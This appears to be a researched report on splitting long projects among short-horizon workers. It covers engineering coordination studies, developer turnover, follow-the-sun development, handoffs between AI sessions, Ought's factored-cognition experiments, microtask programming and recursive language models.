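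Of the 569 dependencies the experts listed, 220 (39%) had no matching contact between teams. The share was 52% for dependencies between components in different groups of teams. Overall, teams skipped 47% of the weak dependencies and 28% of the strong ones, but the statistical analysis found no sign that strength made a bigger difference across group boundaries. Engineers said afterwards that they had mistaken many strong dependencies on other groups for weak ones.

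Many of the gaps did little harm, because some teams got what they needed through a third team and much of the engine's layout was meant to stay the same as in the earlier engine it was derived from. Missing a weak link usually caused a very small loss of performance or durability, though even that can be expensive over an engine's 25 to 30 years of service. Two missed strong links caused major setbacks. One led to overloaded parts in early tests, and Pratt & Whitney had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered the problem until the first engines were in service, when it cost much more to fix.

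Pratt & Whitney had a document meant to prevent this. It broke the engine's requirements down by system, and the teams had to update it regularly. Sosa and colleagues describe two cases in which teams followed the stated requirements and saw no need to meet, so they missed loads passing between their parts that the document did not mention. Any scheme that replaces conversation with written instructions runs a similar risk, because workers can follow the instructions exactly and still build parts that damage each other.

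The opposite mismatch, contact without a listed dependency, was more useful. It accounted for 74 (17%) of the 423 contacts between component teams. Many of those between separate systems concerned dependencies the experts had missed, some of which teams found through experience with earlier engines. A coordinator who had shared information according to the experts' list would have cut off those conversations. The engine also had six integration teams, which had no component of their own and dealt with nearly every other team. On its next engine, Pratt & Whitney set up new teams or widened existing ones to manage the newly found dependencies.

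The study covers one engine at one company, and its evidence on cost comes from a few cases. Talking also takes time, and a team that consulted everyone would have little time left for other work.

### Working from old information

Unlike the engine teams, workers who cannot talk to each other during a task have to act on what they knew when they started, so corrections that are each sensible can add up to too much. Suppose two teams design parts with a shared weight limit, and the latest report shows the parts are 20 kilograms too heavy. Each team removes 20 kilograms. The next report shows 20 kilograms to spare, so each team adds 20, and the product is too heavy again. With three teams doing the same, the error grows from 20 kilograms over to 40 under and then 80 over.

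If *n* teams each correct a share *g* of the reported error, the error is multiplied by 1 − *ng* in each round. The error alternates between too high and too low if *ng* is more than 1, and grows without limit if *ng* is more than 2. The teams can eliminate the error in one round if each corrects 1/*n* of it, but then each team has to know how many others are responding to the same report. Each team's work would pass a check against the report it was given.

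Managers in a car company described something similar. One told a researcher that they "just churn and chase" their tails until somebody admitted that they couldn't meet the launch date. In *Information hiding in product development*, Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues define design churn as the number of open problems in a project going up and down instead of falling steadily. Their "information hiding" is not Parnas's, because the car company's teams were waiting for results they needed.

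In their model, specialist teams continually report their progress to a group responsible for the whole product. That group also solves problems but releases its results only at intervals, so the specialists keep building on the previous release, and each new release creates a batch of problems at once. This delay alone is enough to produce churn in the model, which leaves out changes in requirements, faulty tests and staff moved between emergencies, though these may also cause churn. Churn can occur both in projects that will eventually settle and in projects that never will, so a fall in the number of open problems between two releases is weak evidence that a project is on schedule.

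The researchers applied the model to the interior of a car. Engineers told the stylists every week which shapes could not be built, but the stylists sent out new surface data only about every six weeks. Estimates from a survey of both groups gave a largest eigenvalue of 0.9943 per week, so the project was barely stable. The slowest-settling group of problems would take about 121 weeks to shrink by half, and about three quarters of it would be left after the 52 weeks that the company usually allowed for this stage. The exact times are unreliable because the eigenvalue rests on survey answers of "strong", "medium" and "weak", and when it is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes the times.

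For short-horizon workers, isolation does more harm than the short working time. If somebody merges the results immediately, a worker who starts from the current state of the project and leaves after an hour never relies on information much more than an hour old. In this respect, a series of such workers could do better than the car company. Problems arise when many isolated workers start from the same snapshot, as when a coordinator sends out a hundred subtasks at once, or when somebody discovers a conflict after both workers have left.

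### Agreeing the interfaces first

A project can also remove a loop by settling the disputed point before the work starts. Eppinger and colleagues call this artificial decoupling, which means adding an early task in which both sides agree on what passes between them. They compared two firms developing nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors. At the first firm, the people responsible for the casing, wiring and optics negotiated everything together, which took five to ten rounds and up to six months. The second firm left the wiring out of the first prototype's design, let the casing and optics engineers finish in two rounds over a few weeks, and accepted untidy wires. It tidied the wires for the second prototype and ended with the better product.

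The approach worked because the dependence was mostly one-way. The wiring had to fit the casing and the optics but rarely forced changes in them. The short loop also relied on the casing and optics designers knowing the basic constraints on wiring.

A design rule is an agreement that designers fix first and then treat as binding. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark popularised the term in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Writing a rule takes extra work at the start, when people know least. The two-task example gives a rough idea of when that work is worthwhile. Suppose one extra unit of work fixes the format so well that the optimiser never forces a change. The total is then three units, compared with 3.6 for the loop in the mild case and 13 in the severe case. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the workers have wasted the three units and must go through the loop after all. On average, the rule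 saves work only if the chance of this is below about 17% in the mild case or 77% in the severe case. Even a risky rule can therefore be worthwhile for strongly linked tasks, but these are presumably also the tasks for which a good rule is hardest to write, and one extra unit may be far too little.

A correct rule can also make the product worse. Many manufacturers deliberately add feedback loops, for instance by having production engineers comment on a cylinder head while its designers are still drawing it. Eppinger and colleagues think this slows the early design but makes the parts easier to manufacture, and it may save time overall by avoiding later redesign. If nobody could change the format, the optimiser's author would not have to wait, but the format would leave out whatever the designer had not thought of.

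Researchers can look for such divisions in software by using a program to extract the matrix from the code. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin did this for the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). Scattered volunteers had built much of Linux, while Mozilla began as the code of a commercial browser. Linux was more modular at first, so a change to one of its files could spread to fewer others. Mozilla's developers then redesigned their program to make it more modular, and it surpassed Linux.

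This is good evidence that designers partly determine the coupling in a finished product and can reduce it later. It is weaker evidence about projects in general. The comparison relied on choosing versions of similar size, as TIM Review (2009) pointed out, and it measured the code, not the labour saved by the redesign. A matrix of links between files also misses some dependencies, such as a register convention that two compiler stages can share without calling each other.

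The difference between Linux and early Mozilla may also reflect how their developers were organised. *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin) examines whether products tend to take on the structure of the organisations that make them. People who can seldom meet have a strong reason to write parts that don't require them to meet. If products do tend to mirror organisations, short-horizon workers might drift towards modular designs without anyone planning it, or they might fail on products that are hard to divide that way.

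Modular designs are also attractive to anyone with plenty of cheap labour. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin explain in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* that designers can replace one part without deciding in advance what the replacement will be, which economists call option value. If a product has six modules and workers make ten attempts at each, the project can keep the best version of every module. That gives it the best of a million combinations from sixty attempts, as long as the modules are independent and somebody can tell which version of each is best.

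Some loops run from one project to the next. When Eppinger and colleagues charted how Intel developed a chip, the marks farthest from the diagonal stood for lessons that came too late for the current product and could only help the next one. At Pratt & Whitney, engineers who had worked on the previous engine brought such lessons with them. Short-horizon workers can pass them on only by writing them down.

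## What is lost when work passes from one person to another

Anyone who hands over a project can write down only part of what they know about it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this part is never enough. He thought programming mainly produces an understanding in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

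A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the outside world each piece of code deals with and why the code is written as it is. They can also see when a new request resembles something the program already does, which is how a good programmer decides where a change belongs. Naur thought nobody could write rules for seeing such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face.

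His main example is a compiler. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B got the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion and personal advice from group A. When group B proposed ways to add the new features, several major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and instead used patches that would have ruined its simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Later, other programmers in group B's organisation took over without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

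The documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length. Group B had the facts but did not recognise when they applied, much as Simon's architect might have a note about the boiler and not think of it when enlarging the windows. More documentation would probably not have helped.

Tests would not have caught the problem either. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ways suit the design. A short-horizon worker could therefore pass every check on a subtask and still make the program harder for everyone else to change.

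Naur concluded from this that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people go on running it for years. He thought newcomers have to learn the theory by working alongside people who have it, as music students do with a teacher. He called rebuilding it from documents alone "strictly impossible" and thought a new team would do better to throw the code away and start again. He also thought that a theory has no natural division into parts. If he was right, a project can't divide the theory among its workers.

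Naur's evidence is thin. His only other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The producer's own fault-finders had worked on it for years and could not think of any extra documentation they would want, while programmers at the customers' sites regularly got stuck despite having full documentation. Neither case involved a capable group with plenty of time and good documents but nobody to ask, so his claim that reviving a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible" depends more on his definition of a theory than on anything he observed. He also granted that a revived theory might differ from the original, which would be good enough for many projects if the new theory worked.

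### What each subtask teaches the person who does it

While Naur was mostly concerned with what a programmer knows on leaving, Steve Newman, one of three programmers who built the first version of Google Docs, is more concerned with what a worker learns along the way. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (2025), a post on the blog Second Thoughts, he writes that when he finishes a subtask he has both the code and a slightly better understanding of the problem. He may have found a useful trick for testing, or got "some little nudge" that, together with twenty others, eventually makes him rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each subtask and then loses its memory, none of this learning takes place.

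A worker can write down a testing trick, but slight hints that the project's approach may be wrong are harder to pass on, because a hint too weak to change anyone's mind will also seem too weak to put in the notes. Twenty workers could each notice a hint and leave it out, and the project would never reconsider its approach.

Newman expects this to matter more as projects grow. The first version of Google Docs took three people about four months, and they could keep the whole system in their heads. His later company, Scalyr, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years on a system for analysing computer logs. Fixing its faults one by one would have been unsustainable, so engineers had to look through a month of problems and find one change that would remove a whole category. A newcomer could have read the written report of that month's problems, but Newman thinks seeing the pattern took years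 of experience.

One commenter on the post, a language model researcher, replied that projects in that field average three or four months, that even major ones rarely take more than nine, and that the long ones split easily. Newman also forecast that AIs would manage 100-person-year projects around 2035, by extrapolating from a two-hour time horizon that doubled every seven months. METR's estimates for early 2026 models are already ahead of that pace, but his point about learning doesn't depend on the forecast's timing.

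A small calculation shows why the share of understanding that survives a handoff matters so much. Suppose each stint adds one unit of useful understanding, and each handoff preserves a share *f* of everything understood so far. After many handoffs the stock *K* stops growing, because each stint only replaces what the last handoff lost. Then *K* = *fK* + 1, so

*K* = 1 / (1 − *f*).

If each handoff preserves 90% of the understanding (*f* = 0.9) and stints last a day, the project never has more than ten days' worth of understanding, however long it runs. The lidar designer needed a month or two (about 20 to 40 working days), so workers on day-long stints would have to preserve 95% to 97.5% at every handoff to reach that level. Longer stints raise the limit in proportion. The model is crude, since people who stay also forget things and some subjects take only a day to understand. There also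 seems to be no direct measurement of *f*. The closest thing may be an experiment in which programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it on.

### Developers who leave

In 2010, Audris Mockus used version-control records, which show who changed each line of a program, to study a large telephone-switching system at Avaya during a period of outsourcing and layoffs. According to Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, Mockus found that customers were more likely to report defects in code from parts of the organisation that people had recently left. Arrivals made no apparent difference, perhaps because newcomers start with simple tasks. The measures of organisational change, including departures, explained over 20% of the variation in how prone the code was to faults, though technical complexity mattered more.

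Mockus's result did not replicate at Google. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied his model to the Chrome browser, whose team was growing fast. After they controlled for the number of people who shared each part of the code, both leavers and joiners were associated with fewer defects. The researchers called this unexpected.

Foucault, Palyart and colleagues got a third result in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (2015), which compared two successive six-month periods in five well-known projects. They measured how much code newcomers, leavers and stayers had each changed in every module, and how many bug fixes the module later needed for its size. Modules where newcomers had been more active tended to need more fixes, clearly so in three of the five projects. Leavers' activity showed no clear relationship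 with fixes, which is the reverse of Mockus's finding. But modules where stayers had been more active also tended to need more fixes in four of the five projects, so the researchers may partly have been measuring how busy each module was. They tried to separate newcomers' activity from factors such as module size with a regression, but got no usable result.

Even the newcomer result can change with small technical choices in the analysis. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the analysis on the same projects with four other programs for extracting data from version histories. With three of the four, the correlation was clearly positive in only two of the five projects. Two of the programs, for example, missed most of the modules in one project because many of its Python files lacked the usual ".py" ending.

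Studies like these cannot show that departures cause defects, because people did not leave at random. People may leave because the code already has problems, and layoffs may demoralise those who remain. A thriving project attracts both new developers and more users to report faults. In all of these projects, the people who stayed kept most of the project's memory, so the studies provide little evidence about projects where nobody ever stays.

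In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) counted a file as abandoned when the people who last changed at least 90% of its lines had left the project. At Avaya, 209 files were abandoned in an average quarter and 130 in the median one. The researchers estimated that the worst 5% of quarters averaged 797 files, 3.8 times the overall mean. They based that estimate on a curve fitted to only eight quarters, but Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, found similarly uneven losses in eight open-source projects, with bad quarters between 1.9 and 11.4 times the mean.

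In seven of those eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. This may be harmless, since a file that works and needs no changes doesn't need an expert. The measure also assumes that only the last person to edit a line understands it, which leaves out reviewers.

Wilson (2021), in a review with the same title as Rigby's paper, reports that 81% of the developers who adopted abandoned files at Avaya had at least a year's experience there. The figure for Chrome was 54%, and newcomers in their first three months adopted only 16% of the files. Companies thus cope with departures largely by giving the abandoned code to experienced developers. A project staffed entirely by short-horizon workers would have no such developers, so its losses would probably be greater than the mild ones found in some of these studies.

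Open-source projects sometimes lose all their core developers, the few people whose departure would put a project at risk. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, examined 36,464 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that there was usually only one core developer. About 90% of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of these found a new one. The projects that survived were generally older and had more contributors. An earlier study of 1,932 popular projects, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), found that 16% had been abandoned and that 41% of those survived.

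These figures don't separate lost knowledge from lost interest, and many small projects probably died because nobody wanted them. Some abandoned projects were revived, though, and in 96% of the recoveries that Nourry and colleagues counted, a single new developer did the work. If many of those developers worked from the code alone, Naur was too pessimistic, but some may have already contributed to the project or had help from the previous maintainer.

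### Passing work around the world

In the turnover studies, people typically stay for months or years. Follow-the-sun development is closer to a project that changes staff every evening. A site works on a task for a day, then hands it to a site several time zones to the west, where the workday is just starting, and so on around the globe.

The attraction is speed. A task that takes one person 240 hours lasts 30 working days. Three sites that each work eight hours a day could in principle finish it in ten. If each shift spends *h* of its eight hours reading the last site's notes and writing its own, three sites finish

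3 × (8 − *h*) / 8

times as fast as one. With *h* at two hours, the task takes about 13 days and 320 hours of labour. With *h* at five hours and twenty minutes, the three sites are no faster than one person and use three times the labour.

Carmel, Espinosa and Dubinsky, in *"Follow the Sun" Workflow in Global Software Development*, wrote that follow-the-sun development had few documented successes in industry and was extremely difficult to carry out. *An Initial Framework for Researching Follow the Sun Software* reports that IBM and Infosys both tried it and dropped it because it was too hard to put into practice. Carmel, Dubinsky and Espinosa (2009), in *Follow the sun software development*, presented what they described as a first quasi-experiment on the subject, and found that companies rarely used the method and often misunderstood it.

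Follow-the-sun should be easier than a chain of strangers, because each developer returns the next morning to a project they already know and has to catch up on only sixteen hours of other people's work. Its poor record is therefore a bad sign for daily handoffs between people who have never seen the project. This evidence is not very strong, because the sites also had to deal with different languages, holidays and managers, and a few companies' failures are not enough to show which of these was to blame.

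More systematic data exist on work that spans sites without a daily handoff. In *An Empirical Study of Global Software Development* (2001), Herbsleb, Mockus and colleagues combined surveys with records of code changes and found that cross-site work took much longer than same-site work and needed more people. The extra people seem to explain much of the delay, because calendar time rises with the number of people involved. A later replication with another product at another organisation confirmed the main findings. Part of the delay presumably comes from finding the right person and waiting for an answer. Short-horizon workers who never ask their predecessors anything would avoid that wait but would lack the information their predecessors could have given them.

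### Notes from one AI session to the next

An AI agent has to hand a long job to a new session when its context window, which holds a limited amount of text, fills up. The new session may be the same model with the same general skills, but it has no memory of the job.

Programmers usually use files to carry information from one session to the next. Suppose a series of AI sessions is building the compiler. A task list gives every remaining feature, with a test for each. A progress file records what the last session did and what it left unfinished. The version history stores every saved change with a short message, so a new session can see how the code developed and undo a bad change. Each new session reads the progress file and recent history, runs the tests to check that the compiler still works, and picks one feature to build. When the feature passes its test, the session saves the change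 and updates the files for the next one.

Handoffs can fail in ordinary ways. A session that attempts too much may run out of room halfway through a feature and leave no note about it. If a session marks a feature as finished without testing it properly, later sessions have no reason to look at it again. If a note lists what a session did but not what it tried and gave up on, the next session may waste time on the same dead end.

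*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that splits a request into at most six subtasks. The 104 test requests were everyday ones, such as researching a topic and turning the results into a slide deck. Later subtasks receive the answers and files from earlier ones, but not the step-by-step record of how the agent produced them. The system shortens long web pages to summaries, and when the text fills 90% of the available space, it compresses the older part. A separate final pass compares the finished product with the original request and repairs any defects, because an agent can complete every subtask and still miss a formatting requirement from the first message.

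The researchers switched subtasks and the final check on and off, using the Chinese model GLM-5.2 throughout. Another AI model scored the results against a checklist.

| Setup | Average score | Average minutes per request |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

Splitting the work helped slightly, even though each subtask's working record was discarded. The final check alone helped just as much and took much less time. These differences are small and come from about a hundred tasks, so they could partly be noise. The requests also took the agent less than an hour on average, which leaves little time for Newman's nudges to add up. The need for the memory system is clearer. Zheng and colleagues kept it on in every setup because without it the agent overflowed its context window or lost track of its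 work and could not finish.

Greenblatt's point about how fast AIs take in written material applies here. The blogger codepoetics makes a related reply to Naur in *Holding A Theory*, arguing that code alone conveys part of its theory, as traces that refer to one another, and that language models are "rather inhumanly good" at following such traces. But codepoetics thinks the models lack a theory of the program and so tend to extend it in aberrant ways. Group B had much the same trouble, even with all its documentation.

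Fast reading shortens only one part of the handoff. Let *u* be the part of a human newcomer's reading-in time *r* that goes on rediscovering things nobody wrote down. For an AI that reads *s* times as fast, the reading-in time becomes

*u* + (*r* − *u*) / *s*.

If *r* is four hours and *u* is one, an AI that reads a hundred times as fast needs about 62 minutes. Reading a thousand times as fast would save only about two minutes more. The remaining hour shrinks only if the AI can also rediscover things faster. That is plausible when it means running the code a few hundred times, but less plausible for the lidar, where learning how the device behaves may mean building and testing it.

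AI sessions have an advantage over departing employees because a computer can store everything they read and wrote. OneDayAgent leaves most of that record out of later subtasks to save room, which accounts for part of the loss. A successor that could search the full record might recover the abandoned attempts and even some of the nudges, provided it knew what to look for. It would not find anything the earlier sessions never learned. If the compiler's users care mostly about how fast it runs on old machines, and the only person who knows this mentioned it once in a meeting, each new session will start without that fact and may build the wrong thing.

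## Experiments that split one problem among people who see only a part

The experiment in which programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it on grew out of a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He wanted to build powerful AI systems out of many brief steps, each simple enough for people to trust. Developers would start with a person, or an AI that imitates one, who answers questions within a few minutes. This worker would hand parts of a harder question to copies of itself and combine their replies. Developers would then train a new AI to give the whole group's answers directly, replace the original worker with it, and repeat the process. Christiano called this iterated amplification. Ten-minute tasks also yield training data quickly, the advantage of short tasks that Ngo pointed out.

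The proposal assumes that hard problems can be split into such pieces. Ought, a non-profit research group with Christiano on its board, set out to test this with human volunteers and described its plan in a 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. Each piece would go to one of many "individual agents who don't know the big picture", as Ought put it.

Factored cognition can take two forms. In a relay, workers edit the same document one after another until somebody finishes. In a tree, a worker breaks a question into subquestions, separate workers answer each one without seeing the rest, and somebody combines the answers. Suppose the question is why an operating system crashes when compiled with the new compiler. Relay workers would each read the notes so far and try something. In a tree, one worker might receive only the question "Does this function restore every register it changes?" and answer it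 without knowing about the crash. Relay workers can see everything but have little time to read it. The tree reduces how much each worker has to read, but it depends on somebody asking good subquestions.

### The relay

Ought ran its relay from September to November 2018, under Ben Goldhaber. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles meant to be solved by writing a program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought chose problems that it expected one player to solve alone in 20 to 90 minutes. In the relay, each player got ten minutes, a code editor and a shared document for notes. The relay ended when somebody's program produced the right number, which the website could confirm.

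In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

The 48 hours were spread over 40 problems, an average of only 72 minutes each, or about seven turns. A single player might have needed that long for many of the puzzles, so most of the relays stopped before even a perfectly efficient team could be sure of finishing. The result is therefore not a clear failure, especially since Ought had no comparison group solving the same problems alone. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

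The individual chains are more informative. Players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three turns, each building quickly on the one before. On another puzzle, 13 turns produced an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million, which the website counts as wrong. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers, a puzzle where the program must track which digits a number already contains. One line of the code wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The players made a lot of progress on the rest of the program, but the error was still there when the last of them finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the mathematics and a large program in ten minutes, and could check only the final answer.

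A player later said that some documents had grown to ten pages of things people had tried, with no clear next step, and that a few took the whole ten-minute turn to read. Progress came when the notes included a next step that somebody could do without understanding the whole problem. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in one turn.

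The toy model from the beginning of this report fits this account well. If reading in takes five of the ten minutes, the relay needs twice the normal labour. At eight minutes it needs five times as much, and at ten it never finishes. Reading in also takes longer as the notes grow. If each player adds half a page and reads a page a minute, the twenty-first player has no time left to work. Players noticed this problem, and in at least one relay they suggested in writing that some turns be spent entirely on tidying the notes.

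Ought (2018) reported similar lessons as the relay was ending. Players did better when they made a small contribution and left things in order for the next person than when they rushed to get as far as possible, but they usually needed several turns to learn this. It helped to restate the problem in simpler terms, write tests for parts of it, and keep a list of tasks. Ought also found it hard to tell why a relay had failed, because some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

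### Trees of questions

Ought tested trees of questions with software called Mosaic, which showed each participant one question at a time. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with about 90 seconds for each piece.

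Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in the tree, roughly twelve times as long. In the toy model, that would mean seven or eight seconds of each 90-second turn went to useful work. The slowdown is well within Greenblatt's cap of 100 times, but these were short questions with the whole text available. Ought thought the time limit had made people frantic, and became more optimistic about instead limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It was confident the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably. It judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and said its experiments had probably not reached the hard part yet.

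In March 2019 the group switched from having participants split up a task to having them split up the work of checking somebody else's answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Experts can already answer many questions, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Splitting the task itself had also required enormous trees of subtasks for any interesting task.

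The new experiments were a game in which a judge had to decide which of two experts had correctly described a music critic's opinion of an album. Both experts could read the whole review, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge with the same limits decided which answer to believe, asking further questions if necessary. Neither expert could lie about what the review literally contained.

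This did not work reliably, and the trees were still too big. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict on one review. Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways to divide questions just by trying to win. They found some, but mostly tricks that suited music reviews and the rules of the game. Ought decided that a few people needed to spend concentrated time, rather than short stints, devising strategies for dividing questions.

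### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's last large experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was simpler. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly either true or false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Other participants each judged single steps, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. It collected 2,722 judgments and compared three versions of the argument.

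| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the method could tell some good arguments from bad ones. But Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data, separately for each version, which inflates the figures in all three rows. With two other passing marks, the figure for the version with subclaims fell to 59% and 55%. The difference between 65% and 69% is only two or three claims, too few to show whether splitting the argument further helped. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

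Each judge saw only an accurate extract from a film review, and some made mistakes that a reader of the whole review would have avoided. One false claim they accepted was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered over the whole text, so no short quotation showed this. Judges rejected some true claims for a similar reason. One review, for example, had a paragraph that was favourable as a whole, although no single sentence in it conveyed much about the film's quality.

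As remedies, Ought suggested bigger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the expert's own words, but it did not test them. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, the group finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

### Programming in five-minute pieces

Software researchers had been asking a similar question because they wanted volunteers with ten spare minutes to be able to contribute to a program without first spending days learning it. LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, in *Microtask Programming*, tried this with CrowdCode, a website that divides programming into microtasks. A developer might write part of a function, list cases to test, write one test, or review somebody else's work, and would see only that function or test. CrowdCode created new microtasks as the program grew, because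 the need to fix a function, for example, arises only after somebody has written it and a test has failed.

Fourteen developers worked in two groups for five hours on part of a drawing program. The client had specified four functions and the data they would use. A typical developer submitted a first microtask within 15 minutes, and the median time for every type of microtask was under five minutes. Together they completed 1,008 microtasks, but neither group finished. The researchers then repaired the programs until they passed a separate set of tests, which took 13 lines of changes and additions for one group and 102 for the other, including two functions that nobody had started.

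The developers wrote 490 lines of program code in 44 hours, or about 11 lines an hour, plus 2,920 lines of tests. LaToza and colleagues took these figures as a sign of the extra work that short contributions create, though they had no single developer build the same program for comparison. Reviewing other people's work took 37% of the time. Many tests were redundant, because the developers who listed the cases to test earned good reviews for being thorough and did not have to write the tests themselves. Developers misread a function's description 12 times, and sometimes the code then did one thing while the test expected another.

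*Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues, 2019) tests a later system that avoids these conflicts by dividing the work differently. One developer takes a single behaviour of the program, writes its test and its code, and fixes whatever goes wrong. Nine developers completed 350 microtasks on a small to-do-list service and got 27 of its 34 behaviours right. This was another small program, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the change follows the same logic as the earlier calculation, in which cutting tasks in half multiplied the rework. The test and the code for one behaviour depend strongly on each other, so one person should write both.

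The most realistic trial took place at NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, which needed to replace a web application for its finance staff. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito and Aghayi, 2020) describes how six employees from other projects wrote about 2,800 lines of the new application in their spare hours. They needed less than two hours to get started, and their code had few defects. The application was ready in seven weeks.

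However, two engineers worked on the project full time. One designed the data and the screens. The other wrote the short specifications for the six, answered their questions, and put the parts together and tested them. The second engineer also wrote the three components that required more knowledge of the project and left two to the part-time workers. NTT had used the old application for five years, so it presumably knew fairly well what the new one should do. The trial is good evidence that people who know little about a project can build much of it when somebody who knows it well stays throughout.

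Results are better when the pieces are larger and the workers are professionals. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, hired designers and programmers online and gave them a sequence of modular tasks with planned handoffs. These teams took about half the working time of teams that managed themselves. The structure saved labour, whereas it added labour in Ought's trees, but each expert had a substantial task and could use ordinary professional habits.

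Three of the same researchers, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, later found a limit to this. For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, they followed 22 workers in six online teams, each building a website according to a planned workflow. The plans helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing course when the work did not go as expected. The researchers argued that all sufficiently complex work needs such changes, so fixed workflows may never be able to handle it. A study of six teams cannot establish that claim, which applies only to plans that nobody may revise. Letting workers revise the plan avoids the objection, but each worker then has to know enough to revise it well.

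### Models that hand questions to copies of themselves

Researchers can repeat these experiments with thousands of identical copies of a language model, none of which keeps any memory of earlier tasks. Some early work borrowed directly from crowdsourcing, and *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to identify the ways of dividing work that carry over to language models. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2 to split questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" into web searches and combine the results, but it answered only about 30% correctly. EleutherAI, an open research group, then showed that GPT-3 could solve some arithmetic problems only when they were split into pieces.

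In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People could check each step without reading the book, which was the kind of oversight Christiano wanted. For about 5% of books, the result was as good as a summary by a human. But the model summarises each passage without seeing the later chapters. In a detective novel, it may leave a broken clock out of its summary of chapter two even though the clock is the clue that solves the murder in chapter thirty, and no later step can put it back.

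By 2023, Ought was using models to answer questions about scientific papers. In a method it called iterated decomposition, a developer finds the step where a model's reasoning went wrong and divides that step further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% in describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, and from 38% to 69% in answering questions about language processing papers. The models answered questions in short, isolated steps, but a person who had seen many failures decided where to divide the work.

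Newer systems leave that decision to the model. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model working on a problem can write a marker that opens a call, followed by a subquestion, and then pause. A fresh copy receives only the subquestion and can make calls of its own. The original model then receives the copy's answer, without any of the working, and continues. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement and calls the text visible to the running copy the "active frame". This is Ought's tree with models in place of people, and it has the same weakness. If one copy never returns an answer, the whole calculation has no result, much like the music review that occupied 22 people for two months.

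Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, applied the idea to very long inputs. Their system stores the input as data outside the model, and the model writes short programs to search it, split it and send pieces to copies of itself. The system handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model's context window. They also compared it with other methods on four kinds of long-text task, using OpenAI's GPT-5.

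| Method for comparison | Median advantage of the recursive system |
|---|---|
| Summarising older text when space runs out | 26% |
| An agent that writes code and can also call copies of itself | 130% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | 13% |

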